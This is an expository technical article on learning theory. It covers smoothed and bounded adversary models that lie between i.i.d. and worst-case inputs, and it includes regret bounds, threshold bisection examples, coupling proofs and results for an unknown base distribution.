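# Smoothed and bounded adversary models between i.i.d. and worst-case inputs

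## Independent inputs, worst-case inputs and the ways to limit an adversary

Smoothed and bounded adversary models are mathematical descriptions of where a program's inputs come from, in which an adversary influences the inputs but has limited power. A theorem about how well a learned system will perform needs an assumption about its inputs, and most of learning theory uses one of two. The first is that inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a fresh draw from one distribution that never changes. The second is that a worst-case adversary picks every input, knowing the algorithm and everything that has happened so far. Neither is very believable. Spammers, for example, do not draw their messages from a fixed distribution, but they aren't omnipotent either. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) made roughly this complaint in *Online Learning* and added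 that there was little theory for anything in between.

### The prediction game

*Littlestone's Dimension and Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) describes the basic setting as a game of T rounds. In each round, the environment presents an input, the learner predicts its label, 0 or 1, and the environment then reveals the true label. The learner's loss is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise.

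The learner works with a class of rules, where a rule is any function from inputs to labels. If some rule in the class fits all the data, it makes sense simply to count mistakes. Often no rule fits, and then the usual yardstick is regret:

regret = (the learner's mistakes over T rounds) − (the mistakes of the best single rule in the class over the same rounds)

The best rule is the one with the fewest mistakes in hindsight. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its error rate then approaches that rule's error rate. Only a randomized learner can guarantee this against a worst-case adversary. Suppose the class has two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". An adversary who contradicts a deterministic learner every time makes it wrong T times, while the better of the two rules is wrong at most T/2 times, so the regret is at least T/2.

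An oblivious adversary fixes all its choices before the first round, while an adaptive one can respond to earlier rounds. If the adversary has no other limits, the difference matters only for randomised learners, as Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) point out in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*. An adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out all its answers in advance. The difference matters more when the adversary itself must randomise, because an adaptive adversary can then respond to the results of its own earlier draws.

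Two numbers measure how hard a class of rules is to learn. The VC dimension, written d, governs learning from i.i.d. data and is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension uses a tree instead of a set. Each node holds an input and has a branch for each of the two labels, so the next input may depend on the earlier labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can follow such a tree down and contradict the learner at every level, forcing one mistake per level. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes no more mistakes than this. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) starts from his theorem. *Agnostic Online Learning*,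 by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, extends his results to data that no rule in the class fits perfectly.

The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, because a set of points that the class can label in every way is also a tree with the same input at every node of a given level. Haghtalab and colleagues list the best achievable regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, as about √(T·d) for i.i.d. data and about √(T·L) in the worst case, where d is the VC dimension and L is the Littlestone dimension. The gap between these two rates therefore depends on how much larger L can be than d.

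### Learning a threshold

A class of rules can have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule labels an input 1 if it is at or above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension is 1 because a threshold can label any single point either way, but can never label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0.

The task is easy with i.i.d. inputs. Consider a learner that predicts 1 at or above the smallest input labelled 1 so far, and 0 everywhere else. It errs in round t only if the new input has label 1 and is smaller than every earlier input with label 1. The t inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest one labelled 1, and the probability that the new input is the smallest is at most 1/t. Summing 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T gives at most 1 + ln T expected mistakes, which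 is fewer than 15 in a million rounds. The learner does not need to know the distribution.

Now suppose an adversary chooses the inputs, starting with 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary declares the label to be 0, so θ must lie above 0.5. The adversary then presents 0.75. If the learner now predicts 0, the adversary declares the label to be 1, so θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next input is 0.625. In each round the learner makes a mistake and the interval containing θ halves. The adversary can continue indefinitely because every interval has a midpoint. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while any threshold in the remaining interval fits every label, so the regret is also T. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) draws the same strategy as a tree, with the midpoint of the whole interval at the root, the midpoints of its halves below and so on without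 end, which makes the Littlestone dimension infinite.

Randomising only halves the learner's expected number of mistakes. The adversary can't foresee the learner's random choices, so it labels each midpoint by flipping its own coin and moves to whichever half the label allows. Any prediction is then wrong with probability exactly 1/2, and the learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation. Guessing at random would do no worse. This agrees with a general theorem of Filmus and colleagues that the optimal expected number of mistakes is half the average depth of the best such tree. The coin-flipping adversary never looks at the learner's predictions and could write out its whole sequence beforehand, so even an oblivious adversary can defeat every learner here.

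*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) calls this gap the main motivation for studying prediction beyond the worst case. However, bisection needs an extra binary digit in every round, and real inputs have finitely many digits. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give exact counts for finite grids. With c thresholds, the most mistakes an adversary can force is log₂ c, rounded down, so storing numbers in 32 bits would limit the adversary to about 32 mistakes. Rounding gives real protection for a single threshold, but less for richer rules. If the rule is a union of j intervals and the grid is large enough, each doubling of the grid adds 2j mistakes, one for every endpoint. For boxes in many dimensions, the optimal number of mistakes grows like the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the grid size, a result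 of Chen and Maass that Daga and Ramu cite, so rounding protects less as inputs have more coordinates.

It also matters which part of the data the adversary controls. Rakhlin and colleagues studied a hybrid adversary that chooses the labels maliciously but must draw the inputs from a fixed distribution. Regret against it stays close to the i.i.d. level however it chooses the labels. Control over the inputs is therefore what raises regret, so it is natural to limit that control.

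### Worst input, then slight noise

The best-known way to limit an adversary came from studying the gap between the simplex method's running time in practice and in the worst case. The method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, solves linear programs, which ask for the largest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polyhedron, and the method moves from corner to corner of it, improving the value until no step helps. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But from 1972 onwards, for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, theorists constructed linear programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

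Averaging over random linear programs gave more favorable results, but they were unconvincing because the programs people actually solve have structure that random ones lack. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2008; first version 2001) combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses any linear program. The model then adds a small independent Gaussian error to every number in the constraints, with standard deviation s relative to the size of those numbers, before the algorithm runs. The smoothed complexity is the maximum, over all programs the adversary could choose, of the running time averaged over the noise. The order is essential because the adversary chooses before the noise is added and so cannot correct for it. As s approaches zero, the measure becomes the worst case, and when s is large enough to swamp the original numbers, it becomes the average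 case.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has smoothed complexity polynomial in the size of the linear program and in 1/s. Intuitively, a simplex walk can take many steps when the polyhedron's corners are nearly flat, because passing each one barely improves the objective, but corners are seldom nearly flat after random noise is added. Their proof uses a stepping rule that follows the outline of the polyhedron's shadow on a plane, and bounds the expected number of corners in that shadow. In an interview with SciLogs, *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeated Teng's comparison to someone trying to build a bad example "with boxing gloves on".

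Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the original bound was of order n⁸⁶k⁵⁵/s³⁰ for k variables and n constraints. Their own bound has a leading term of k^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4)/√s steps, and they prove that no simplex method can improve on the factor 1/√s by more than logarithmic terms.

The same two researchers are among the sharpest critics of the explanation. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, note that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are nonzero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. The theorem does not hold in general for noise that leaves the zeros unchanged. With one standard stepping rule, a classic bad example still takes exponentially many steps, even under noise of constant size. The theory also predicts that more noise helps, while software manuals tell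 users to supply their numbers as precisely as they can. In one benchmark problem, independent changes of 0.1% to the awkward-looking coefficients of a single constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average, which suggests that those coefficients are related in ways that independent noise destroys.

The disagreement is about what the noise represents, not about the mathematics, and it is harder to resolve when the adversary is real. People don't write linear programs to make the solver slow, so the noise there only has to describe accidents, whereas an opponent who wants the bad outcome will avoid the noise if possible.

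### Three limits on an adversary

One can limit how concentrated the adversary's choices are, how much of the data it touches, or how much it can compute.

Rakhlin and colleagues generalized limits on concentration. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution from a permitted set, and the input is drawn at random from that distribution. The data are i.i.d. if the set contains only one fixed distribution, and the adversary is worst-case if it contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one point. A σ-smooth adversary is between these extremes because it can only use distributions that give each event at most 1/σ times its probability under a base distribution μ. The threshold game shows why this should help. If the adversary must draw each input uniformly from an interval of width w, the input lands in a gap of width g with probability at most g/w, and bisection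 shrinks g very quickly.

One way to limit an adversary is to cap how much of the data it controls, so that most of the stream is unaffected. Suppose that the inputs are i.i.d. and their labels come from a threshold fixed in advance, but an adversary may insert m more points of its choice, each correctly labelled. The cautious learner makes at most m mistakes on the inserted points. Its earlier bound of 1 + ln T still holds on the i.i.d. inputs, because an extra 1-labelled point can only shrink the region where it errs. Richer classes of rules need more elaborate learners, some of which may abstain from predicting.

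Limiting the adversary's computation would not help in the threshold game, where the adversary only has to average two numbers per round. In other settings the limit can be decisive, because an input that defeats a system may exist even though no feasible search would find it, just as a stranger's account has a password that an attacker can't feasibly guess.

### Regret and failure rate

Theorems in this field give two kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse. One is a regret bound, which applies to a system that keeps learning. It assumes that the learner receives the true label after every round, and it compares the learner with the best rule in a class, which may itself be poor. It also limits only the total regret. Regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is excellent by the standards of the theory, but it doesn't show which rounds go wrong or how badly.

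A bound on the failure rate p applies to a fixed system, where p is the probability that the system fails on one input drawn from μ. It requires no later labels and no comparison with other rules, but p depends on μ. Whether p is one in a million or one in ten, a worst-case adversary who knows one failing input can submit it every time, and the system then fails with probability 1. Similarly, Rakhlin and colleagues chose regret because "probability of error" has no fixed meaning when the source of the data keeps shifting.

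If the cautious threshold learner is frozen after n rounds of i.i.d. data, its expected failure rate on the next draw is at most 1/(n + 1). *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) cites a general and efficient conversion of this sort, which turns any learner that handles worst-case sequences into one with a guarantee for i.i.d. data. Thresholds rule out a general conversion in the opposite direction, because the learner that makes fewer than 15 mistakes in a million i.i.d. rounds makes one in every round against an adversary that uses bisection.

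## The smoothed adversary in online learning

A σ-smooth adversary draws each input from a distribution p of its own choice. It can base p on everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past predictions, but for every set A of possible inputs p must satisfy

p(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ

where μ is the base distribution and σ lies between 0 and 1. If σ = 0.01, for example, a set that contains one in a thousand draws from μ can receive at most a tenth of the adversary's probability. If μ gives every single point probability zero, as the uniform distribution on an interval does, the adversary cannot aim at a point at all. When σ = 1 it has to use μ itself, and the inputs are i.i.d.

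Haghtalab and colleagues describe the adversary more concretely when μ is uniform on a finite set. The adversary in effect chooses a subset containing at least a fraction σ of the inputs, possibly at random, and the input is drawn uniformly from that subset. With a million possible messages and σ = 0.01, the adversary can choose any 10,000 messages, and one of them is drawn at random. It can choose a different 10,000 in the next round. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) allows any base distribution and leaves the labels unrestricted, so the adversary can look at the input before choosing its label.

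This limit soon slows bisection. In the threshold game, let μ be uniform on the unit interval, and suppose the labels fit some threshold θ. The adversary can force a mistake only when an input lands in the gap where θ can still lie, because the earlier labels settle the label of every other point. An input lands in a gap of width g with probability at most g/σ. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can roughly halve the gap in each round until it is about 0.01 wide, which takes around seven rounds. Once the gap is 0.0001 wide, the adversary needs 100 rounds on average to hit it, and at a width of one millionth it needs 10,000. Each hit narrows the gap and makes the next hit less likely, so the number of mistakes the adversary can force grows like the logarithm of T.

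### From thresholds to every class of finite VC dimension

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari posed the problem in 2011. They argued that bisection relies on infinite precision, which no real opponent has, and they credited Posner and Kulkarni (1993) with the idea of limiting an adversary by perturbing its inputs. In Rakhlin et al.'s model, the adversary picks a point, and noise drawn uniformly from an interval of width w is added to it, so w has the same role as σ.

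Their proof for thresholds cuts the unit interval into T^a equal cells, with a at least 3. Two noisy inputs share a cell with probability at most 1/(w·T^a), and there are fewer than T² pairs, so it is very likely that all T inputs fall in different cells. Two thresholds in the same cell then disagree on at most one input, and the learner loses almost nothing by considering only one threshold per cell. That leaves a finite number of rules, and regret against a finite set of rules grows only with the logarithm of its size. The result is

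regret ≤ 2 + √(2T·(4 ln T + ln(1/w)))

Over 10,000 rounds this comes to about 912 if w = 0.01 and about 1,009 if w is one millionth. Without noise, the adversary can force 5,000. Rakhlin and colleagues were surprised that so little noise was enough.

They proved a similar bound for half-spaces, which are rules with a flat boundary in several dimensions, but each proof used a grid built for that class. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) points out that the bounds also did not reach the logarithmic regret that is possible when some rule fits every label. The larger open question was whether finite VC dimension is enough for any class. Haghtalab showed in 2018 that it is enough against oblivious smooth adversaries. She then studied adaptive ones with Roughgarden and Shetty in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*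 (2020), but their bound depended on the bracketing number. This number counts how many pairs of functions are needed to sandwich every rule in the class closely from above and below, and it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

The 2021 paper by the same three authors got rid of the bracketing number. For any class of VC dimension d, some learner has expected regret of order

√(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) + d·ln(T/(dσ))

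against every adaptive σ-smooth adversary, ignoring constants and ln ln factors. Suppose d = 10 and T is a million. The first term is about 12,700 for σ = 0.01 and about 15,900 for σ = 0.000001, so making the adversary's distributions 10,000 times more concentrated raises the bound by only a quarter. The i.i.d. rate √(T·d) is about 3,200.

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that the dependence on σ is nearly the best possible. They divide the unit interval into 1/σ pieces of length σ. The uniform distribution on one piece is σ-smooth, so the adversary can choose the piece but not the point within it. If every rule gives all points in a piece the same label, the adversary is playing the worst-case game on 1/σ points. With a single threshold, it can bisect for about log₂(1/σ) rounds, which is six when σ = 0.01. To get a class with VC dimension d, they divide the pieces into d groups and give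 each group its own threshold. The Littlestone dimension of that class is about d·log₂(1/(dσ)), so the regret is at least of order √(T·d·ln(1/(dσ))). The upper bound differs mainly in having a T inside the logarithm.

The adversary in this lower bound is oblivious, so adaptivity adds little to a smooth adversary's power. Smoothness has much the same effect as rounding the inputs to a grid with 1/σ cells, but the effect comes from the adversary's own imprecision.

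### Picking from a list

The learner in the upper bound replaces the class with a finite cover. This is a set of rules chosen so that each rule in the class disagrees with some rule in the set on at most a fraction ε of draws from μ. A cover of at most (41/ε)^d rules always exists. The learner then runs Hedge on the cover. Hedge is a standard method that gives each rule a weight, lowers the weights of rules that err, and predicts with a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Its regret against the cover is of order √(T·d·ln(1/ε)). Building the cover requires knowing μ, and Liu and Roy (2026) prove in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that with logarithmic loss the task is harder when μ is unknown. The cover is also too large to use in practice. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound on its size is about 10⁴⁶ rules.

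The best rule in the class may still do better than its approximation in the cover. The two disagree on a set with μ-probability at most ε, so a smooth adversary hits that set with probability at most ε/σ per round, and at most Tε/σ times in expectation over T rounds. This bound is enough for a single rule fixed in advance, but regret compares the learner with whichever of infinitely many rules turns out best. An adaptive adversary can also see where its early inputs fell and aim later ones at the same disagreement set. Earlier proofs ruled this out by using the independence of the draws across rounds, which is guaranteed only if the adversary is oblivious.

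A coupling solves the problem. In probability theory, a coupling is a way of generating two random processes together so that one can compare them outcome by outcome. Here one process is the adversary's inputs and the other is a long list of independent draws from μ. Rejection sampling shows how to generate them together:

1. In each round, draw k inputs Z₁, …, Z_k independently from μ.
2. The adversary names its distribution p for the round. Let r(z) be the density of p relative to μ at the point z. Smoothness means that r(z) is never more than 1/σ.
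3. Go through the k draws in order and accept each Zᵢ with probability σ·r(Zᵢ), which is a valid probability because it is at most 1. The first accepted draw is the adversary's input.
4. If all k draws fail, draw the input directly from p.

The probability that a given draw lands in a set A and passes the test is σ·p(A). Adding this up over all possible inputs gives an acceptance probability of σ, so an accepted draw lies in A with probability p(A). The procedure therefore produces inputs with exactly the adversary's distribution. It fails to use the list in a given round with probability (1 − σ)^k, which is at most e^(−σk). Over T rounds the total probability of a failure is at most T·e^(−σk), and this equals δ if

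k = (1/σ)·ln(T/δ)

With σ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, k is about 1,380. With probability at least 99%, every one of the adversary's 10,000 inputs is among the 1,380 ordinary draws for its round. This holds even if the adversary is adaptive, because each round has fresh draws that are independent of the past. The proof uses this list of draws, but nobody has to make it in practice. Haghtalab and colleagues used a slightly different construction, starting from uniform distributions on subsets. Block and colleagues later found a much simpler proof that works for any μ.

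The regret bound follows from counting list entries. If all the inputs are on the list, the number of inputs in a disagreement set is at most the number of list entries in that set. The list consists of kT independent draws from μ, so standard results for i.i.d. data bound this number for all disagreement sets at once. The list is k times longer than the real sequence, but the learner can compensate by choosing ε roughly k times smaller, which has little effect on the regret because the regret depends on ε only through a logarithm.

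A smooth adversary is therefore close to someone who picks from a list of ordinary inputs. For σ = 0.01, it is like a spammer who chooses from 1,380 ordinary messages each time and sends the one most likely to get through. Conversely, a person who picks from k fresh draws can land in a set A only if at least one of the draws does, which has probability at most k·μ(A), so they are a σ-smooth adversary with σ = 1/k. The two descriptions differ only by the factor ln(T/δ), about 14 in the example. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies smooth adversaries alongside a model with an explicit list, in which the learner receives K hints in every round and one of them is the true input.

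However, this is reassuring only if σ is not too small. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the adversary chooses each one before uniform noise of width 0.1 is added. Relative to the uniform distribution, σ is then about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The regret bound is poor but not meaningless, because it depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), which is about 230. For half-spaces with d around 100, its first term is roughly 155,000 mistakes in a million rounds, before constants. But the list would need more than 10¹⁰¹ entries per round, and a list that long contains something close to any input the adversary might want, so requiring inputs to be "ordinary" no longer excludes anything.

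### Real-valued predictions and looser limits

Many learners predict a number, such as a price or a probability, and for these the VC dimension needs a scale below which differences don't count. A class of functions shatters m points at scale α if the points can be given fixed reference levels such that, for every way of assigning "above" or "below" to the points, some function in the class is at least α/2 above or below each level as assigned. The largest such m is the scale-sensitive VC dimension, which *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) calls the fat-shattering dimension.

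Block and colleagues showed that this dimension determines regret against smooth adversaries much as it does for i.i.d. data. If the dimension grows no faster than d·ln(1/α) as the scale α shrinks, the regret is of order √(d·T) times (ln T)^(3/2) · ln(T/σ). For richer classes, where the dimension grows like α^(−p), the regret grows like √T if p is at most 2 and like T^(1 − 1/p) if p is larger. With p = 4, the regret over a million rounds is about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

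Their proof also relies on the list, but in a different way. A worst-case version of the scale-sensitive dimension is at most the ordinary one times a factor logarithmic in the number of possible inputs. This bound is useless by itself when there are infinitely many inputs, but the coupling replaces them with a list of kT points, about 13.8 million in the earlier example. A learner who knew such a list could make at most 23 mistakes in the threshold game, by predicting so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds.

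The title of their paper could mislead, because learning against a smooth adversary is about as easy as learning from i.i.d. data in general but can be much harder than learning from i.i.d. draws from μ. Suppose 99% of draws from μ are one trivial input on which all rules agree. A learner with i.i.d. data from μ would see any other input in only about 1% of rounds, but an adversary with σ = 0.01 can draw from that remaining 1% in every round. About 14 of the 1,380 draws in the list are difficult, and the adversary needs only one of them. Block and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that regret can exceed what the difficulty of μ would suggest by a factor that grows as a power of 1/σ.

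Two more recent papers study how far one can loosen the limit on the adversary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) starts from an arbitrary set of permitted distributions and recovers the smoothed bounds up to factors of ln T. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) gives a nearly complete characterization of the sets of distributions that make every class of finite VC dimension learnable. Its condition, generalized smoothness, requires that sets with small probability under μ have small probability under every permitted distribution, though not necessarily within the fixed ratio 1/σ. For instance, the adversary might be able to give a set up to the square root of its probability under μ, so that a one-in-a-million event happens once in a thousand rounds. Learning all these classes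 therefore requires some limit on how much the adversary can inflate the probability of rare events, but not the exact form of σ-smoothness.

### When smoothness is not enough

The list argument works whenever extra inputs can only make things worse. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of tuning a parameter between 0 and 1 when performance jumps at certain values. The task is difficult if many jumps fall in the same narrow interval, and adding jumps never reduces the number there. A worst-case adversary can put 10,000 jumps in one place. If the adversary is smooth with σ = 0.01, any interval of width 0.0001 will contain at most around 100 of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the adversary is adaptive.

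Smoothness may not help in other problems, where inputs can cancel each other out. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes smoothed learning as an approximation to independence that constrains each round separately. The adversary can still coordinate its choices across rounds, and in online discrepancy this is enough to worsen the algorithm's results. In this problem, vectors with n coordinates and length at most 1 arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must immediately give each a plus or minus sign. It aims to keep every coordinate of the running sum of signed vectors close to zero. In medical trials, for example, patients arrive one by one, and the two treatment groups should be balanced in traits such as age and weight.

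A worst-case adversary always sends a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the current sum. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the sum grows by 1 whichever sign the algorithm chooses. After T rounds the sum has length √T, so at least one coordinate has size √(T/n) or more. Against an oblivious adversary, algorithms can keep the largest coordinate to order ln(nT).

A smooth adversary can't send a vector exactly perpendicular to the current sum, but it can come close. Haghtalab and colleagues let it draw uniformly from a thin slab of the unit ball, centered on the plane perpendicular to the sum and extending 1/(n²T²) to each side. The slab contains at least 1/(20n²T²) of the ball's volume, so the adversary is σ-smooth for that σ. The vectors are so close to perpendicular that the choice of sign hardly affects the sum's length, and the sum's largest coordinate still reaches order √(T/n)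 with probability at least 1 − e^(−T/12). For 10 coordinates and 10,000 rounds, σ is 5 × 10⁻¹². A σ this small would barely affect a regret bound, because ln(1/σ) is only 26.

But σ shrinks as n and T grow in this example, and an adversary with σ fixed at 0.01 could not keep the sum growing forever. Suppose the slab extends a distance h to each side and the sum has length ℓ. A typical vector leans by about h/2 along the direction of the sum. If the algorithm always chooses the sign that shortens the sum, the squared length changes by at most about 1 − hℓ per round on average, so growth stops when ℓ is around 1/h. In the example, 1/h is n²T², which is far longer than the sum can become in T rounds. The theorem excludes a bound that depends only on logarithms of n, T and 1/σ, like the one for prediction.

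Such a bound holds again if every distribution the adversary uses is also isotropic, meaning that its vectors vary equally in all directions. The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues then keeps every coordinate below order ln²(nT/σ), even against an adaptive adversary. The slab is not isotropic because its vectors hardly vary along the current sum. Whether smoothness is enough thus depends on how the adversary does harm. Smoothness makes it difficult to hit small sets repeatedly, as the adversary must in prediction, but in discrepancy the adversary only needs vectors that are nearly useless to the algorithm, and these make up a large part of the ball.

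### Weakening the benchmark instead

Another approach leaves the adversary unrestricted and compares the learner with a less demanding benchmark. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, change how regret counts the mistakes of the best rule. In their first version, a rule gets credit for an input only if it gives the correct label to every point within distance γ of it. The learner only has to label the input itself. If N balls of radius γ are enough to cover the space of inputs, their learner's expected mistakes exceed those of the best rule, counted in this way, by at most

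√(T·d·ln(e·N/d))

where e is the base of natural logarithms. No assumption about the source of the inputs is necessary.

The learner moves each input to the nearest of N fixed points and runs a method like Hedge over all the ways rules in the class can label those points. There are at most (e·N/d)^d such labelings. If a rule is correct throughout the ball around an input, it is also correct at the fixed point inside that ball, so the learner has a rule that does at least as well as the benchmark. For thresholds on the unit interval with γ = 0.001, 500 points are enough, and the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 270. Reducing γ to one millionth raises the bound to about 380.

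When the adversary uses bisection, every input from the tenth round on is within 0.001 of the threshold that fits the data, so the new benchmark counts that threshold as wrong on all of them. A threshold further away gives all these late inputs the same label, so it is wrong on about half of them if the adversary chooses labels by flipping a coin. The learner is also wrong on about half. Its regret is small because the new benchmark is weaker, but it makes just as many mistakes as before.

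Montasser and colleagues study two other benchmarks. One adds Gaussian noise of scale s to each input and credits a rule only if it labels noticeably more than half of the noisy copies correctly. The other applies to real-valued functions and requires the correct sign by a margin of more than γ. These functions must not change too quickly as the input changes, and they prove that the regret bound fails without some such condition. In all three versions, the regret depends on the VC dimension, or its real-valued counterpart, and only logarithmically on the tolerance.

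Older regret bounds based on margins usually grew much faster as the margin γ shrank. The Perceptron, a 1958 method for learning half-spaces, has regret of up to √(T/γ²) against a related benchmark for inputs of length at most 1. For γ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is useless because it equals the number of rounds. The new bound for half-spaces in n dimensions is √(T·n·ln(1 + 2/γ)), or about 730 with 10 dimensions. Unlike the Perceptron's bound, it grows with n, and with 2,000 dimensions it would also be useless. For general classes, the bound includes both the VC dimension and the logarithm of N, which grows in proportion to n, and a matching lower bound shows that some classes need both.

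If a learner adds Gaussian noise to every input before predicting, even a worst-case adversary can only choose where the noise is centered, so the adversary is smooth. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of n dimensions, the regret bound for smooth adversaries applies with 1/σ equal to the volume of the input space divided by (√(2π)·s)^n. However, the benchmark must also label noisy inputs. These bounds therefore limit the number of mistakes only if some rule in the class is correct by a margin on most of the inputs, which is not guaranteed because the adversary chooses them.

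## Smoothed learning when the reference distribution is unknown

A learner that runs Hedge on a finite cover has to know the base distribution μ, because μ determines which rules are similar enough to stand in for one another. Learners for i.i.d. data don't need to know the distribution. The cautious threshold learner, for instance, works for any distribution. In practice, nobody can write down the distribution of the prompts people send to a chatbot or the traffic that reaches a server. An operator could sample from old logs, but the guarantee would then hold only if the adversary were smooth relative to those logs. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, describe a known μ as an extra assumption about nature that is often hard to justify.

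Knowing the reference distribution μ lowers the regret a learner can achieve. Until recently, every known efficient algorithm for learning from a smooth adversary with arbitrary labels also required knowing μ.

### Fitting past data as a basic step

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data so far. With i.i.d. data, this is nearly all a learner has to do. Finding that rule can be hard in theory, but standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent often come close, so theorists assume an ERM oracle, a routine that takes any list of labeled inputs, possibly with weights, and returns a best-fitting rule in one step. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it needs only a polynomial number of oracle calls and a polynomial amount of other computation.

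Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that an oracle isn't enough for efficient learning against a worst-case adversary. With N rules to choose from, an algorithm generally needs computation of order √N to get any useful regret bound, as Haghtalab, Han and colleagues report. The regret only has to grow with ln N, which is about 106 for a cover of 10⁴⁶ rules, while √N is 10²³.

Smoothness gets around this barrier if the learner can sample from μ, as two groups showed in 2022. In the binary algorithm of Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, the learner draws a random number of extra inputs from μ in each round, labels them by flipping coins, adds them to the real data and calls the oracle once. The extra data makes the learner's choice more stable. Without it, one new label can change which rule fits best, and an adversary can exploit that. The extra inputs must fall where the adversary's next inputs might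 fall, and the coupling with a list of draws from μ ensures this.

The regret is of order √(T·d/√σ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is worse than the regret of Hedge on a cover, which depends on σ only through ln(1/σ). Haghtalab, Han and colleagues also prove that fast algorithms cannot avoid some loss, since any algorithm with a running time well below √(d/σ) has regret of at least order √(T·√(d/σ)). With d = 1, this running-time threshold is only 1,000 steps for σ = 10⁻⁶, so the lower bound rules out very little, but the threshold rises to 10⁵⁰ steps for σ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

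### Learning without μ

In 2024, Block, Rakhlin and Shetty showed that plain ERM works without knowledge of μ if the labels are given by a function in the class plus mean-zero noise. Their general bound grows like 1/σ, but later papers cite ERM as achieving regret of order √(T·d/σ) for classes of finite VC dimension d.

ERM fails when the labels are arbitrary, even if there is only one possible input and therefore nothing to learn about μ. With the rules "always 0" and "always 1", it can be wrong every time, like any deterministic learner. For example, if ERM breaks ties in favor of 0 and the labels alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, it predicts 0 in the first round and is wrong. "Always 1" is then ahead by one, so ERM predicts 1 and is wrong again, which restores the tie. Over 10,000 rounds ERM makes 10,000 mistakes, while each rule makes only 5,000.

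*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gave the first algorithm for arbitrary labels and unknown μ. A simple version divides the rounds into blocks and uses past inputs in place of μ. At the start of each block, it finds every way the rules in the class can label the inputs seen so far, keeps one rule for each labeling, and runs Hedge on these rules until the block ends.

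This would fail if the adversary could keep finding regions that past inputs give no information about. Suppose it uses a new region in each block and sends inputs there with probability q per round. Smoothness means that each region has probability at least qσ under μ, so there can be at most 1/(qσ) disjoint regions. With σ = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the adversary runs out of new regions after at most 1,000 blocks. Blanchard proves a bound of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, for any smooth adversary.

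The simple version has regret of order (d·T²/σ)^(1/3). His full algorithm, R-Cover, repeatedly splits the blocks in half and achieves regret of order √(T·d/σ)·(ln T)^(5/2) without knowing σ. But it is far too slow for rich classes, because it may have to consider about 2T^d labelings, which is 2 × 10⁴⁰ for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

### The price of not knowing μ

The factor 1/√σ in Blanchard's bound is the best possible. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty found the same lower bound independently, and it holds even when a rule in the class fits every label. The proof hides a run of bisection inside μ. For thresholds with T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, it works like this:

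1. Before the first round, the adversary writes out a run of bisection with 994 points, using coin flips as labels. This fixes the threshold θ.
2. In each round, it sends the next point of the run with probability of about 0.1. Otherwise it sends a filler input, 0, whose label is always 0.
3. The base distribution μ gives the filler probability 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among the 994 points, so each has a probability of about 0.001.

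The adversary is σ-smooth because it sends any given point with at most 100 times that point's probability under μ. The learner can do no better than chance on the label of each new point, so it makes about 490 mistakes. In general, Blanchard's theorem guarantees at least √(T·d·(1 − σ)/σ)/12 mistakes or T/24, whichever is smaller.

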